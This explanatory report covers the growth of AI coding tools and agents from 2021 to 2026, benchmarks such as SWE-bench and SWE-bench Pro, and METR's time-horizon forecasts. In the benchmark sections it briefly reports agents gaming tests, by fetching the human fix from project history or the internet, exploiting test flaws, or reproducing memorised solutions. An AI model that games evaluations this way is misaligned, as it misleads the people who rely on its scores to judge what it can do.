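# Forecasting improvement in AI coding ability, and how early product experience misleads

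## What is an AI coding tool, and what changes between versions?

An AI coding tool is a program that uses a language model to write, change or explain software. GitHub Copilot, the first widely used one, appeared in 2021 as a code completion tool that suggested the next few words or lines while a programmer typed. By late 2026 the main products were coding agents. In a coding agent, a language model reads files, edits code, and runs commands and tests, repeating these steps until it marks the task as finished. The strongest agents run on frontier models, the most capable models available at a given date.

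Many programmers formed their opinion of these tools partway through the tools' development. In *Five Stages of Grief With the Rise of AI*, Neil Henning describes trying Copilot in the editor VS Code sometime in 2025. He found it "a really bad auto-complete at best", and it kept interrupting his typing with long suggestions that were often wrong. He admits he was already inclined to think badly of AI, and afterwards he wrote off all AI coding tools as useless.

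Henning describes code completion. His verdict also covered agents, which work quite differently and which other programmers were using heavily that same year. Armin Ronacher (2025), for example, had spent most of his time in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, but by June 2025 he mostly used Anthropic's agent Claude Code, "almost entirely hands-off".

Programmers who started with a low opinion of AI coding tools and later changed their minds tend to credit new tools. One whom Simon Willison (2025) quoted in April 2025 had long opposed using AI for programming but was won over by "the latest models + tools". Ash Furrow immediately hated Copilot in 2021 and now finds it hard to understand coders who reject such tools outright. In *My personal tipping point*, a developer who blogs as levon003 (2026) dates the change to the week of January 12–16, 2026, when agents running the model Claude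 Opus 4.5 wrote most of his code. These anecdotes show that reversals happen, but not how common they are, because people who tried again and stayed unimpressed have less reason to write about it.

This report is about how fast the coding ability of AI models will grow, and how much people can infer from a past trial, good or bad, about the tools that exist now or will exist in a year. Answering either question clearly requires knowing what a "version" of such a tool consists of.

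### How a language model writes code

A language model continues text. It receives a prompt as a series of tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. The surrounding software adds a token to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Willison's *How coding agents work* gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". Larger models with more training data can continue harder prompts. If the prompt introduces a Python function that downloads a file, the likely continuation is that function's code. This process doesn't run the code, so a suggestion can look right and still fail.

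Chat works the same way. The software lays out the conversation as a script with labeled turns, and the model continues the script from the start of the assistant's turn. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the software sends the whole conversation again each time. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long conversation or a large program can exceed that limit.

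An agent adds a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. The harness lists the available tools in the prompt and specifies a format for requesting one. When the model outputs a request, the harness carries it out and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. If one of the tools runs commands, the model can run tests and use the results in deciding what to do next. In *What is agentic engineering?*, Willison says he has settled on the definition "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He estimates that a simple loop takes a few dozen lines of code and that a good one takes much more work.

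In 2025, frontier models also gained what vendors call reasoning, which means the model generates text that works through the problem before replying. This is meant to improve the result, but it uses more tokens and so costs more. Many agents let the user set how much reasoning to allow.

### One bug fix in three forms

In an invented example of a small bug, an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 dollars or more but charges the delivery fee to a customer who spent exactly 50. The code checks whether the total is greater than 50, when it should check whether the total is at least 50.

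With code completion, the programmer does nearly all the work. She reads the complaint, finds the faulty line, deletes it and starts to type a new one. The tool uses the current file and the position of the cursor to suggest the rest of the line in grey, and she presses Tab to accept it. Jeremy Howard (2021) described this in *Is GitHub Copilot a blessing, or a curse?*, in the first weeks of Copilot. He typed the name and description of a function that should write text to a file, pressed Tab, and got the body. But the tool doesn't have access to the customer's complaint, so if the rest of the file says "greater than", the suggestion may well repeat the bug. The programmer also has to run the tests herself.

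In a chat window she can state the problem. She pastes in the function and the complaint, and the model returns an explanation and a corrected function, which she copies into the file. If a test then fails, she pastes in the error message and asks again. The model works only with what she or the editor supplies, so if the invoicing code has a second copy of the 50-dollar rule, that copy stays wrong unless she thinks to look there. Thoughtworks' *GitHub Copilot and me*, a developer's account of more than two years with Copilot on one client's project, describes the first chat version as "merely ChatGPT inside the IDE" (the programmer's editor). It could take in only a few open files, and it saved only seconds, on questions of syntax.

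With an agent, she hands over the complaint itself. In GitHub's May 2025 description of its coding agent, she assigns the issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests) to Copilot as she would to a colleague. The agent starts a virtual machine, copies the code base onto it, searches for the relevant code, edits it and runs the project's tests. Its search would probably also find the second copy of the rule. The agent then gives her a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared code base that others review and may merge. She reads it and comments on anything that looks wrong, and the agent revises it. If a project required reviews, GitHub's default settings did not let the person who had asked for the pull request approve it.

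### Timeline, 2021 to late 2026

These releases changed what a user could delegate:

- June 29, 2021: GitHub (2021) opened a technical preview of Copilot with a limited number of places. A programmer could hand over the rest of a line, or a whole function.
- 2023: Copilot Chat launched, as GitHub's *Bringing developer choice to Copilot* recounts. Users could ask for an explanation or a piece of code in ordinary language.
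- April 2025: Copilot gained an agent mode inside the editor. TechTarget's *New GitHub Copilot agent edges into DevOps* contrasts it with the agent that followed a month later, which works in the background and to which a team can give several tasks.
- May 2025: OpenAI announced Codex, a cloud agent that works on tasks in parallel, according to Neowin's *Microsoft takes on OpenAI Codex with the new GitHub Copilot coding agent* (2025). The following week, on May 19, GitHub (2025) put its own background agent into public preview. Users could now assign an issue and come back to a pull request.
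- November 2025: Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The product form stayed as it was, but *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on Martin Fowler's software site, treats this model together with the Claude Code harness as the moment when much harder problems came within reach. Its author stopped writing code by hand around then, after almost four decades.
- September 1, 2026: Copilot's code review feature became able to approve pull requests, according to GitHub (2026), so users could delegate part of the reviewing too.
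- Late 2026: Programmers run agents in large groups. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, published an emulator of its own services that a "huge swarm of agents" wrote, in the words of Willison (2026). The project took in 29,684 commits (recorded changes) in its first three weeks, about 1,400 a day. In November GitHub (2026) gave VS Code users a way to see which of their agent sessions need them first.

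### What differs between two people's "experience of AI coding"

In November 2025 a reader of the Linux news site LWN complained that Copilot was slow at restructuring code and seemed lost in larger code bases. Another reader replied that "it's a naming thing", because several tools are called Copilot (LWN 2025). The article under discussion probably meant the chat mode, this reader said, while the complaint was about completion. Even people who mean the same form of tool can have used very different tools.

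The most obvious difference between versions is the model, but the harness can matter as much. The developer at Thoughtworks asked Copilot's agent mode, in the IntelliJ editor, to convert part of an old code base from JavaScript to the stricter language TypeScript. The plan included a large conversion that later proved unnecessary. The plugin stopped after every couple of files until prompted to continue, and it often failed to run the compiler or the tests, so the developer ran them by hand and pasted in the output. The developer gave up after an hour or so and thought the agent revolution was "just another big lie". Then GitHub released Copilot CLI, an agent that runs in the terminal. Given a fairly similar request, it produced a plan without the unnecessary conversion, and a working prototype a few minutes later.

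The two attempts are not a clean comparison, because the developer does not name the model used in either and had become more skilled between them. Still, stopping after two files and failing to start a compiler look more like faults of the plugin than of the model. One model can also run in many harnesses. GitHub (2026) offered OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra in ten places at once, including five editors, a terminal, a phone app and the background agent.

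The AI coding tools a person gets to try depend a good deal on what they pay. *Revisiting Using AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a review on the technology site Hackaday, used Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5, which was available for free. The review consulted a ranking based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare models. Haiku 4.5 averaged 72% for coding, while the two leaders averaged a little over 83%. Access also varies among paid plans. When Copilot's background agent came out in May 2025, only the more expensive plans included it, and subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan waited until June 26, when GitHub (2025) extended the preview to them. In November 2026, GitHub again left out the Pro plan when it added Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Business customers did get Fable 5.2, but it was switched off until an administrator enabled it, so an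 employee of a paying company could easily have judged Copilot without it.

The computation allowed per task is harder to notice. One of the two leaders in Hackaday's ranking is listed as Claude 4.7 Opus "Thinking High Effort", because the same model at a lower setting is in practice a different tool. Most users keep the default setting, which vendors change. In August 2026, GitHub announced a new default effort level, "Balanced", for Copilot's code review (GitHub, 2026).

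The way a person uses the tool also changes. A developer at the consultancy Scott Logic (2026) began by telling Copilot to write an application, with disastrous results. Short prompts left out requirements the developer had not thought to specify, such as that the code should compile, and long prompts overran the context window. Working in smaller steps, and planning and reviewing before implementing, gave better results but took longer. The paid version, which had a larger context window, also worked better. Because the developer made both changes during the same period of learning, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

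How well a tool works also depends on the task and the code base. At launch, GitHub recommended its background agent for tasks of low to medium complexity in well-tested code, where the agent can check its own work. In *Is GitHub Copilot Any Good?*, Chris Krycho (2023) found that about a third of Copilot's completions were wrong on repetitive boilerplate, and basically all were wrong on everything else. His own work was mostly restructuring and building new things, where the completions failed most, and he turned automatic suggestions off within days. He was more careful than most in confining his verdict to Copilot "as it exists today".

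First reactions to Copilot differed even when the product was about as constant as it has ever been. In *AI, as I've experienced it*, samwho found it "magical" in late 2021 because it picked the right variables and generated entire suites of tests. Furrow had hated Copilot the same year, and a new model probably doesn't explain the difference.

### How a product keeps its name while its model changes

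Copilot first ran on Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with extra training on code. Its chat feature launched on GPT-3.5 and moved to GPT-4, and GitHub then changed the base models several more times, up to GPT-4o. On October 29, 2024, GitHub announced that users could choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After that, someone who said "I use Copilot" could be using a model from any of the three companies. The name Codex has also changed meaning. In 2021 it referred to the model inside Copilot, but since May 2025 it has referred to an OpenAI agent that competes with Copilot.

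Some users do not choose their model and may not know which one they have. In mid-2026 GitHub removed manual model choice from Copilot's free and student plans, as Dutch IT Channel's *GitHub schrapt handmatige modelkeuze voor gratis Copilot-varianten* reported. An automatic system now picks the model based on the task, service availability and plan limits, so two people comparing their experiences of the free plan may have used different models.

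Users who choose their model cannot keep it for long. On September 1, 2026, GitHub withdrew Claude Opus 4.5 from most of Copilot, less than a year after its release and under eight months after levon003's tipping point with it. GitHub also withdrew Gemini 3.1 Pro that day and suggested Gemini 3.7 Flash as a replacement. On October 19, GitHub (2026) retired Gemini 3.7 Flash, along with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and three others. A Copilot user who had switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro as suggested was on a third model within seven weeks.

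## How much better at coding is each new generation of models?

The obvious way to compare model generations is to give them the same tasks. The best-known set of coding tasks comes from Jimenez, Yang and colleagues' *SWE-bench* (2023). Reported scores have climbed from about 2% in 2023 to over 90% in 2026. Much of that rise comes from better models, but some comes from changes in the test and the harness.

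### How SWE-bench works

Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept only merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after each fix, and kept as tasks the 2,294 pull requests where at least one test went from failing to passing.

For each task, testers give the model the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. The model has to produce a patch, a list of lines to change, without seeing the tests. The testers then apply the patch and run two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass on the corrected code. The second set passed before and should still pass, which guards against a patch that repairs one thing and breaks another. The patch counts as a success only if every test passes.

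If the online shop's delivery-fee bug were a SWE-bench task, one hidden test might place an order for exactly 50 dollars and check that the fee is zero. Other tests might check that a 40-dollar order is still charged the fee and that invoices still add up. A model that made delivery free for everyone would pass the first test but fail the 40-dollar one, and so fail the task.

The human fixes are mostly small, averaging 33 changed lines in 1.7 files, but the code bases average 438,000 lines, so finding the right place to edit is a large part of the work. Passing the tests is easier than writing a fix that a project's maintainers would accept.

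For the first models tested, a search program put files that looked relevant in the prompt, and the model wrote one patch without running anything, rather than working as an agent. Claude 2, the best of them, resolved 1.96% of the issues, and only 4.8% when it was given exactly the files that the human fix had changed. The set-up partly explains these low scores. With a limit of 27,000 tokens, the search program found none of the needed files in almost half of the tasks, and fewer than half of Claude 2's patches were in a format that could be applied to the code.

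### The scores, 2023 to 2026

Claude 2's score of 1.96% and the 80.9% that Claude Opus 4.5 reached in November 2025 come from different tests. Claude 2 was tested on the original SWE-bench, and Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, an easier subset of 500 tasks. People often compare the two scores anyway, and the web page *SWE-Bench Progression Timeline* presents the difference as a "41x improvement".

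OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that many of the original tasks were unfair. One task's hidden test required an exact warning message that the issue never mentioned. To create the subset, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers checked each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI then ran GPT-4o on both tests in the same harness. It scored 16% on the original and 33.2% on Verified, so changing the test doubled the same model's score.

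The subset is easier mostly because it is fairer. Under 10% of its tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with about 22% of the original set. But OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of the same estimated difficulty, as one would expect from removing impossible tasks.

A like-for-like history has to treat the two tests separately. The figures below come from Jimenez and colleagues, the SWE-bench news page and leaderboard, OpenAI, and Anthropic.

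| Test | Date | System | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | October 2023 | Claude 2, one patch from retrieved files | 1.96% |
| Original | 2024 | Claude 3 Opus, same method | 3.79% |
| Original | March 2024 | SWE-agent, an early coding agent | 12.47% |
| Original | August 2024 | Best on the leaderboard | 20% |
| Original | April 2025 | Best on the leaderboard, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.83% |
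| Verified | August 2024 | GPT-4o in the harness Agentless | 33.2% |
| Verified | July 2025 | mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness | 65% |
| Verified | November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
| Verified | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% |

Progress was still large on each test taken separately. On the original test, the best score rose about seventeenfold in 18 months. On Verified, the share of issues left unresolved fell from two thirds to under a fifth in the 15 months to November 2025. We can't attribute all of this progress to the models, because the harness changed too. Only the first two rows of the table use the same harness, and between them the score roughly doubled from one generation of Claude to the next.

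The SWE-bench team now runs every model in the same minimal loop, with only a command line, to make comparisons fairer. But it warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of the loop may not be comparable, because models request actions differently in each version.

### Why the test stopped separating good models from better ones

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near its ceiling that it no longer separates better models from worse ones. On Verified, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they judged 59.4% of the problems seriously flawed. For example, one hidden test imported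 a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the issue, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

The audit also found contamination, meaning that the models' training data had included the problems or their solutions. The tasks come from public code, which AI companies train on. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the full human fix for one task when given only the task's ID number. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 could also reproduce fixes in detail.

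These findings make high scores hard to interpret. About 82 problems, or 16% of the test, are flawed, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. Yet Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, part of what Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) called "a striking leap" in benchmark scores. It must have passed at least 50 of the flawed problems, and it may have done so by guessing what the hidden tests required or by remembering the solutions. OpenAI had seen signs of memory in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning drew on release notes that described the later fix.

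OpenAI may also have set the ceiling too low. The research institute Epoch AI hand-checked 40 of the 85 issues that none of the top five systems had solved and found 14 invalid. It estimated an error rate of about 6% for the whole test, which would put the ceiling near 94%, very close to Mythos Preview's score. On either estimate, a better model could hardly score higher on Verified.

### SWE-bench Pro and what followed

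OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Scale AI built it with longer tasks, and its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. It lasted less than a year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that frontier models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

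The faults push scores both up and down. Some hidden tests were too strict, as on Verified. Others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass, and human reviewers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of all tasks. So a score of 80.3% probably includes some fixes that do not work and leaves out some correct ones.

The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also found that agents with a command line could avoid solving a task by looking up the human fix in the project's recorded history or downloading the repaired version from the internet. The center hid the history, blocked access to GitHub, and ran all models in one plain harness. Claude Opus 4.5 then resolved 51.4% of the tasks and its successor, Opus 4.6, resolved 56.7%, a gain of about 5 points. Anthropic's own figures were 51.6% and 53.4%, a gain of less than 2 points. Each score on 731 tasks has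 a standard error of nearly 2 points, so gaps of this size are weak evidence about a single pair of models.

By late 2026, test builders were turning to material that models could not have memorized. In September, *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) reported results on ten tasks from private code bases licensed from companies, such as correcting billing or migrating customers. The best of eight combinations of model and harness, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra came second. With only ten tasks, one task more or less could move a score by ten points. Still, a leading model fails more often than not on this sort of work, whereas models have scored above 80% on public tests.

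Other results from November 2026 are also reasons not to treat a model's rank on one scale as its ability at everything. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

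Tests of larger jobs are replacing tests of single fixes. In May 2026 the SWE-bench team released ProgramBench, in which models write whole programs from scratch. The evaluation group METR also uses long, open-ended tasks, but its researchers find that these are starting to have problems too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities that are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

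### How much time does a newer model save?

A benchmark score does not measure how many hours a model saves its user. METR tried to measure that directly in a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026. All participants had the same task, which was to speed up a script for fine-tuning (extra training for an existing model). The researchers randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active human time.

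People working with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The two models came out less than five months apart.

Random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison of users who chose their own model. People who pay for the newest model may be more skilled or pick different work, but neither difference could systematically bias the result here. Everyone also worked on the same task, so nobody had to compare a current tool with their memory of an old one.

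The figure of 1.8 is a ratio of working time, not of how fast the scripts ran. Work of this kind usually has diminishing returns, with large savings early and small ones later. Once progress is slow, a slightly better result can take several more hours, so the ratio can be large even when the scripts differ little in speed. The ratio would probably also be different with a cut-off other than eight hours.

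The result also doesn't carry over easily to other programming, because an agent can measure a script's running time repeatedly by itself, and most software work has no such metric to optimize. All participants had an AI model, so the pilot doesn't measure the gain over working without one. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full studies.

### Why a modest gain can feel sudden

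levon003 and the author of *November Inflection* both describe a sharp change around Opus 4.5. But the best score on Verified rose by only six points in the half-year around that model's release. Saturation may have hidden some of the improvement. Simple arithmetic offers another explanation.

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* regardless of what happened before, and one failed step ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing the task is then *p*<sup>20</sup>, which is 36% when each step is 95% reliable and 82% when each step is 99% reliable.

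| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Raising a model's success rate on each step from 95% to 99% removes four fifths of the errors. Someone who uses the model for five-step tasks sees a decent tool get somewhat better, while someone who gives it 100-step tasks sees success go from almost never to more than one time in three. The longest task with at least an even chance of success grows from 13 steps to 68.

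An agent saves a programmer time only once its success rate passes a threshold. Suppose that she could do the 20-step job by hand in 90 minutes, that checking an agent's attempt takes her 40 minutes, and that she starts again from scratch after each failure. If the agent succeeds 36% of the time, she needs 2.8 attempts on average, which take nearly two hours, so doing the job by hand is faster. If it succeeds 82% of the time, she needs 1.2 attempts and spends about 50 minutes, a little over half the time the job takes by hand. A small improvement in the agent's reliability at each step can therefore determine whether it saves her time.

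Real agents can notice an error, for instance from a failed test, and repair it, which violates the assumption that steps are independent. *Fable 5.2 One-Shotted My Nephew's Dream Game* (Toumbourou, 2026) gives an example. Toumbourou had early access to Claude Fable 5.2 and left it overnight to finish a video game. The agent wrote a bot to play the game, ran it through all twelve stages, and checked the screenshots for problems. His nephews loved the result, whereas the version he had made by June with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "wasn't worth playing for more than a couple of minutes".

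Fixing mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them. If a model gets 95% of steps right and catches and fixes four out of five of its mistakes, only 1% of steps leave a lasting error. Its chance of completing 20 steps is then 82%, the same as for a model that gets 99% right and never checks its work. So a model that gets better at catching and fixing its mistakes, or whose harness makes it run the tests, can improve a great deal on long tasks without making fewer mistakes.

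Independence can also fail in the other direction. An agent that misreads the request at the start may carry out every later step correctly and still deliver the wrong thing. Failures also tend to cluster in particular tasks. In OpenAI's 64 runs of o3 on Verified, the model solved 362 of the 500 problems consistently, and all its failures were on the other 138. If every problem had the same risk of random slips, the failures would have been spread across the whole set. So a user's second attempt at a failed task is less likely to succeed than the average score suggests.

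### Where the gains come from

The improvement between generations has several sources, some of which require a new model. One of these is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers can make the model larger, train it for longer, or use better data and methods to get more out of the same computing power. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the company's recent acceleration.

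Another source is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a programming task many times, software runs the tests on each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Code suits this method well because no human has to grade the attempts. The procedure used to build SWE-bench can supply the tasks. Jimenez and colleagues used it to collect 19,000 more examples from 37 other projects, but they trained their own model, SWE-Llama, the older way, by having it imitate the human fixes. SWE-Llama resolved only 0.7% of the original test.

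Training models against tests should help most with work that has tests. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", based mainly on one optimization task and on information from Anthropic. A programmer who mostly decides what to build may notice a smaller improvement.

The amount of computation used on each task also affects scores. With more of it, a model can reason for longer, read more of the code, or make several attempts and keep the best. But when the search program could give Claude 2 up to 50,000 tokens of code instead of 13,000, the model's score fell from 1.96% to 1.22%, even though the program found more of the right files. Later models make better use of extra computation. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its harness and test environments for Verified, changed its token limits, and reran key models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*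 reports that the same models' scores improved significantly.

Harnesses can make an even larger difference. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness, as OpenAI noted in 2024. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the real-world change between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex rather than better models. That fits the Thoughtworks developer's experience with two Copilot harnesses. But harnesses cannot explain all of the change. In July 2025, mini-SWE-agent reached 65% on SWE-bench Verified with about 100 lines of code, so much of the ability must come from the model itself.

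Users get the benefits of pretraining and reinforcement learning only through a new model, but a better harness arrives as an ordinary software update. Users can often raise the computation per task themselves through the effort setting.

People who use cheaper models may gain the most from a harness update. In the Center for AI Safety's plain harness, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% on SWE-bench Pro and the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4%. Switching to OpenAI's own harness, Codex, raised those scores to 54.7% and 52.1%, closing most of the gap between the two models.

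## How is the pace of improvement measured and projected?

Benchmarks like SWE-bench Verified saturate, so tracking progress for longer requires a scale on which scores can keep rising. The best-known one is METR's time horizon. It is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Another, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one number.

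Measuring tasks in human time makes sense only if that time predicts how well models do. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported in March 2025 that the time experts took strongly predicted a model's success, and that models hardly ever failed at the shortest tasks. METR thought that agents had more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single step. That fits the arithmetic of the 20-step task, which one uncorrected error can ruin.

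### How METR computes a time horizon

METR begins by timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, as they complete each task as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.

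The tasks come from three collections. RE-Bench contains research engineering tasks in machine learning, HCAST covers a wider range of software work, and the third has much shorter tasks. Software can score all the tasks automatically.

To test the model, METR staff then choose a harness, fix obvious problems on a small practice set, and have the agent attempt every task in the main set six times, for a total of roughly a thousand runs. Each run has limits on tokens and time. Staff also check for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the test instead of solving the task.

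Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns the length of a task into a probability of success:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log<sub>2</sub> h − log<sub>2</sub> t)))

Here *p* is the predicted probability that the agent completes a task, and *t* is the time a human expert needs for it. The horizon *h*, in the same unit as *t*, is the task length at which *p* is 50%. The positive slope *b* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The function exp raises *e*, about 2.718, to the given power. The base-2 logarithm rises by one each time a length doubles, so the difference between the two logarithms is the number of doublings between the task and the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, that difference is zero, exp(0) is 1, and *p* is one half.

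Suppose a model has a horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.6. To find its 80% horizon, we set *p* to 0.8. The exponential term must then equal 0.25, so 0.6 times the number of doublings must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is about 1.39. That gives 2.3 doublings, and 10 hours halved 2.3 times is about 2 hours. The same curve gives these predictions:

| Time a human expert needs | Predicted success |
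|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% |
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

A programmer who wants to hand over work without checking it needs a success rate far above 80%. On this curve, the success rate reaches 99% only for tasks of about three minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

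A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can still consistently succeed or fail on many of them. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures clustered on particular tasks, as o3's did in its 64 runs on SWE-bench Verified.

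### What a time horizon does not mean

A ten-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it would take a person, though people often read it as meaning that an agent can work alone for ten hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so one might finish a ten-hour task in two hours. An agent that runs all night, like the one that finished Toumbourou's video game, may have been doing work of almost any difficulty.

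METR counts separate small jobs as short tasks, however many there are. For example, it treats a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

A model with a ten-hour horizon will complete some 20-hour tasks and fail some one-hour tasks. The horizon is therefore not the longest task a model can do, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it that way in its introduction.

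The human in the definition is a newcomer to the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. In the delivery-fee example, a freelancer might need an hour to find and fix the comparison, while the programmer who wrote the checkout code might need five minutes. An agent that does this one-hour task would save that programmer at most five minutes.

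### Doubling times from March 2025 to November 2026

To estimate the pace, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the horizon's doubling time.

In the original paper, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other METR researchers (2025) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

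METR released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take a human eight hours or more, up from 14. METR calculated that the time horizon doubled about every 131 days for models released since 2023.

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next big update in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the doubling time was now roughly 3.6 months.

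| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, March 2025 | Since 2019 | About 7 months | |
| Original suite, later models added | Since 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 |
| Original suite | Since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 |
| Original suite | Since 2024 | 109 days | |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | |
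| November 2026 update, as Faisal reports it | Not stated | About 3.6 months (110 days) | |

The three headline doubling times (7 months, 131 days and 3.6 months) cover different periods, and the choice of period matters a lot, so their decline doesn't establish a steady acceleration. On the January 2026 data, a line through models since 2024 already gave 89 days, faster than the figure reported in November. There is good evidence that growth was faster after 2023 than before, but much weaker evidence that it sped up again during 2026. Newsroom America and Faisal both describe the original chart as showing a doubling about every four months, but METR's original figure was seven months.

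Changing the tasks also changed the estimates for models that had already been measured. In Time Horizon 1.1, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the March 2023 version fell from 5.4 to 3.5. GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320. Lower estimates for the early models and higher ones for the recent models made the trend line steeper, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth.

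METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. One task may be much harder for a model than another that takes a person the same time. If the added short tasks were harder for models than the old short ones, and the added long tasks easier than the old long ones, the measured ability of weak models would fall and that of strong models would rise. METR also rewrote or re-timed 53 of the tasks it kept and moved to new testing software, which had a smaller effect.

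The long-run doubling time barely changed, at 196 days, but this is a weaker check than it looks because METR remeasured only 14 of 33 models. It had to reuse the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the early end of the trend line couldn't change.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that took people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. So a model needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

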